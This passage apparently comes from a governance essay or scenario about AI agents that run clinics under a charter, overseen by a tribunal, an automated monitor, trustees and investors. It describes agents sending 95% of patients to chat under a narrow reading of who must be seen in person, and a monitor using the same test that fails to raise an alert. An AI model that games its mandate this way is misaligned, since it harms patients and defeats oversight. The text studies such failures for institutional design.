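The tribunal then signs the ruling, has someone write it into the monitor's rules, and tests the new wording on past appointments. The buildings stay open, but three months later the agents are sending 95% of patients to chat because they apply a very narrow test of who needs to be seen in person. If the monitor applies the same test, it won't raise an alert. Hospital admissions might reveal the problem, or a nurse might complain. The tribunal could then act quickly because it has already ruled on what the charter requires.

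If the directors ignored the ruling, the association could ask a judge to enforce it. That could take months, but the leases would continue in the meantime because the landlords would still be waiting for the tribunal's signature.

The investors could still ask the trustees and the association to delete the word "primary" from the charter, and they might have a good case if the only alternative were bankruptcy. The agents would supply most of the financial forecasts, so an outside accountant should check those forecasts before the trustees and the association decide. If they agreed to the change, a judge could check whether they had followed the procedure, but probably not whether they had chosen well.
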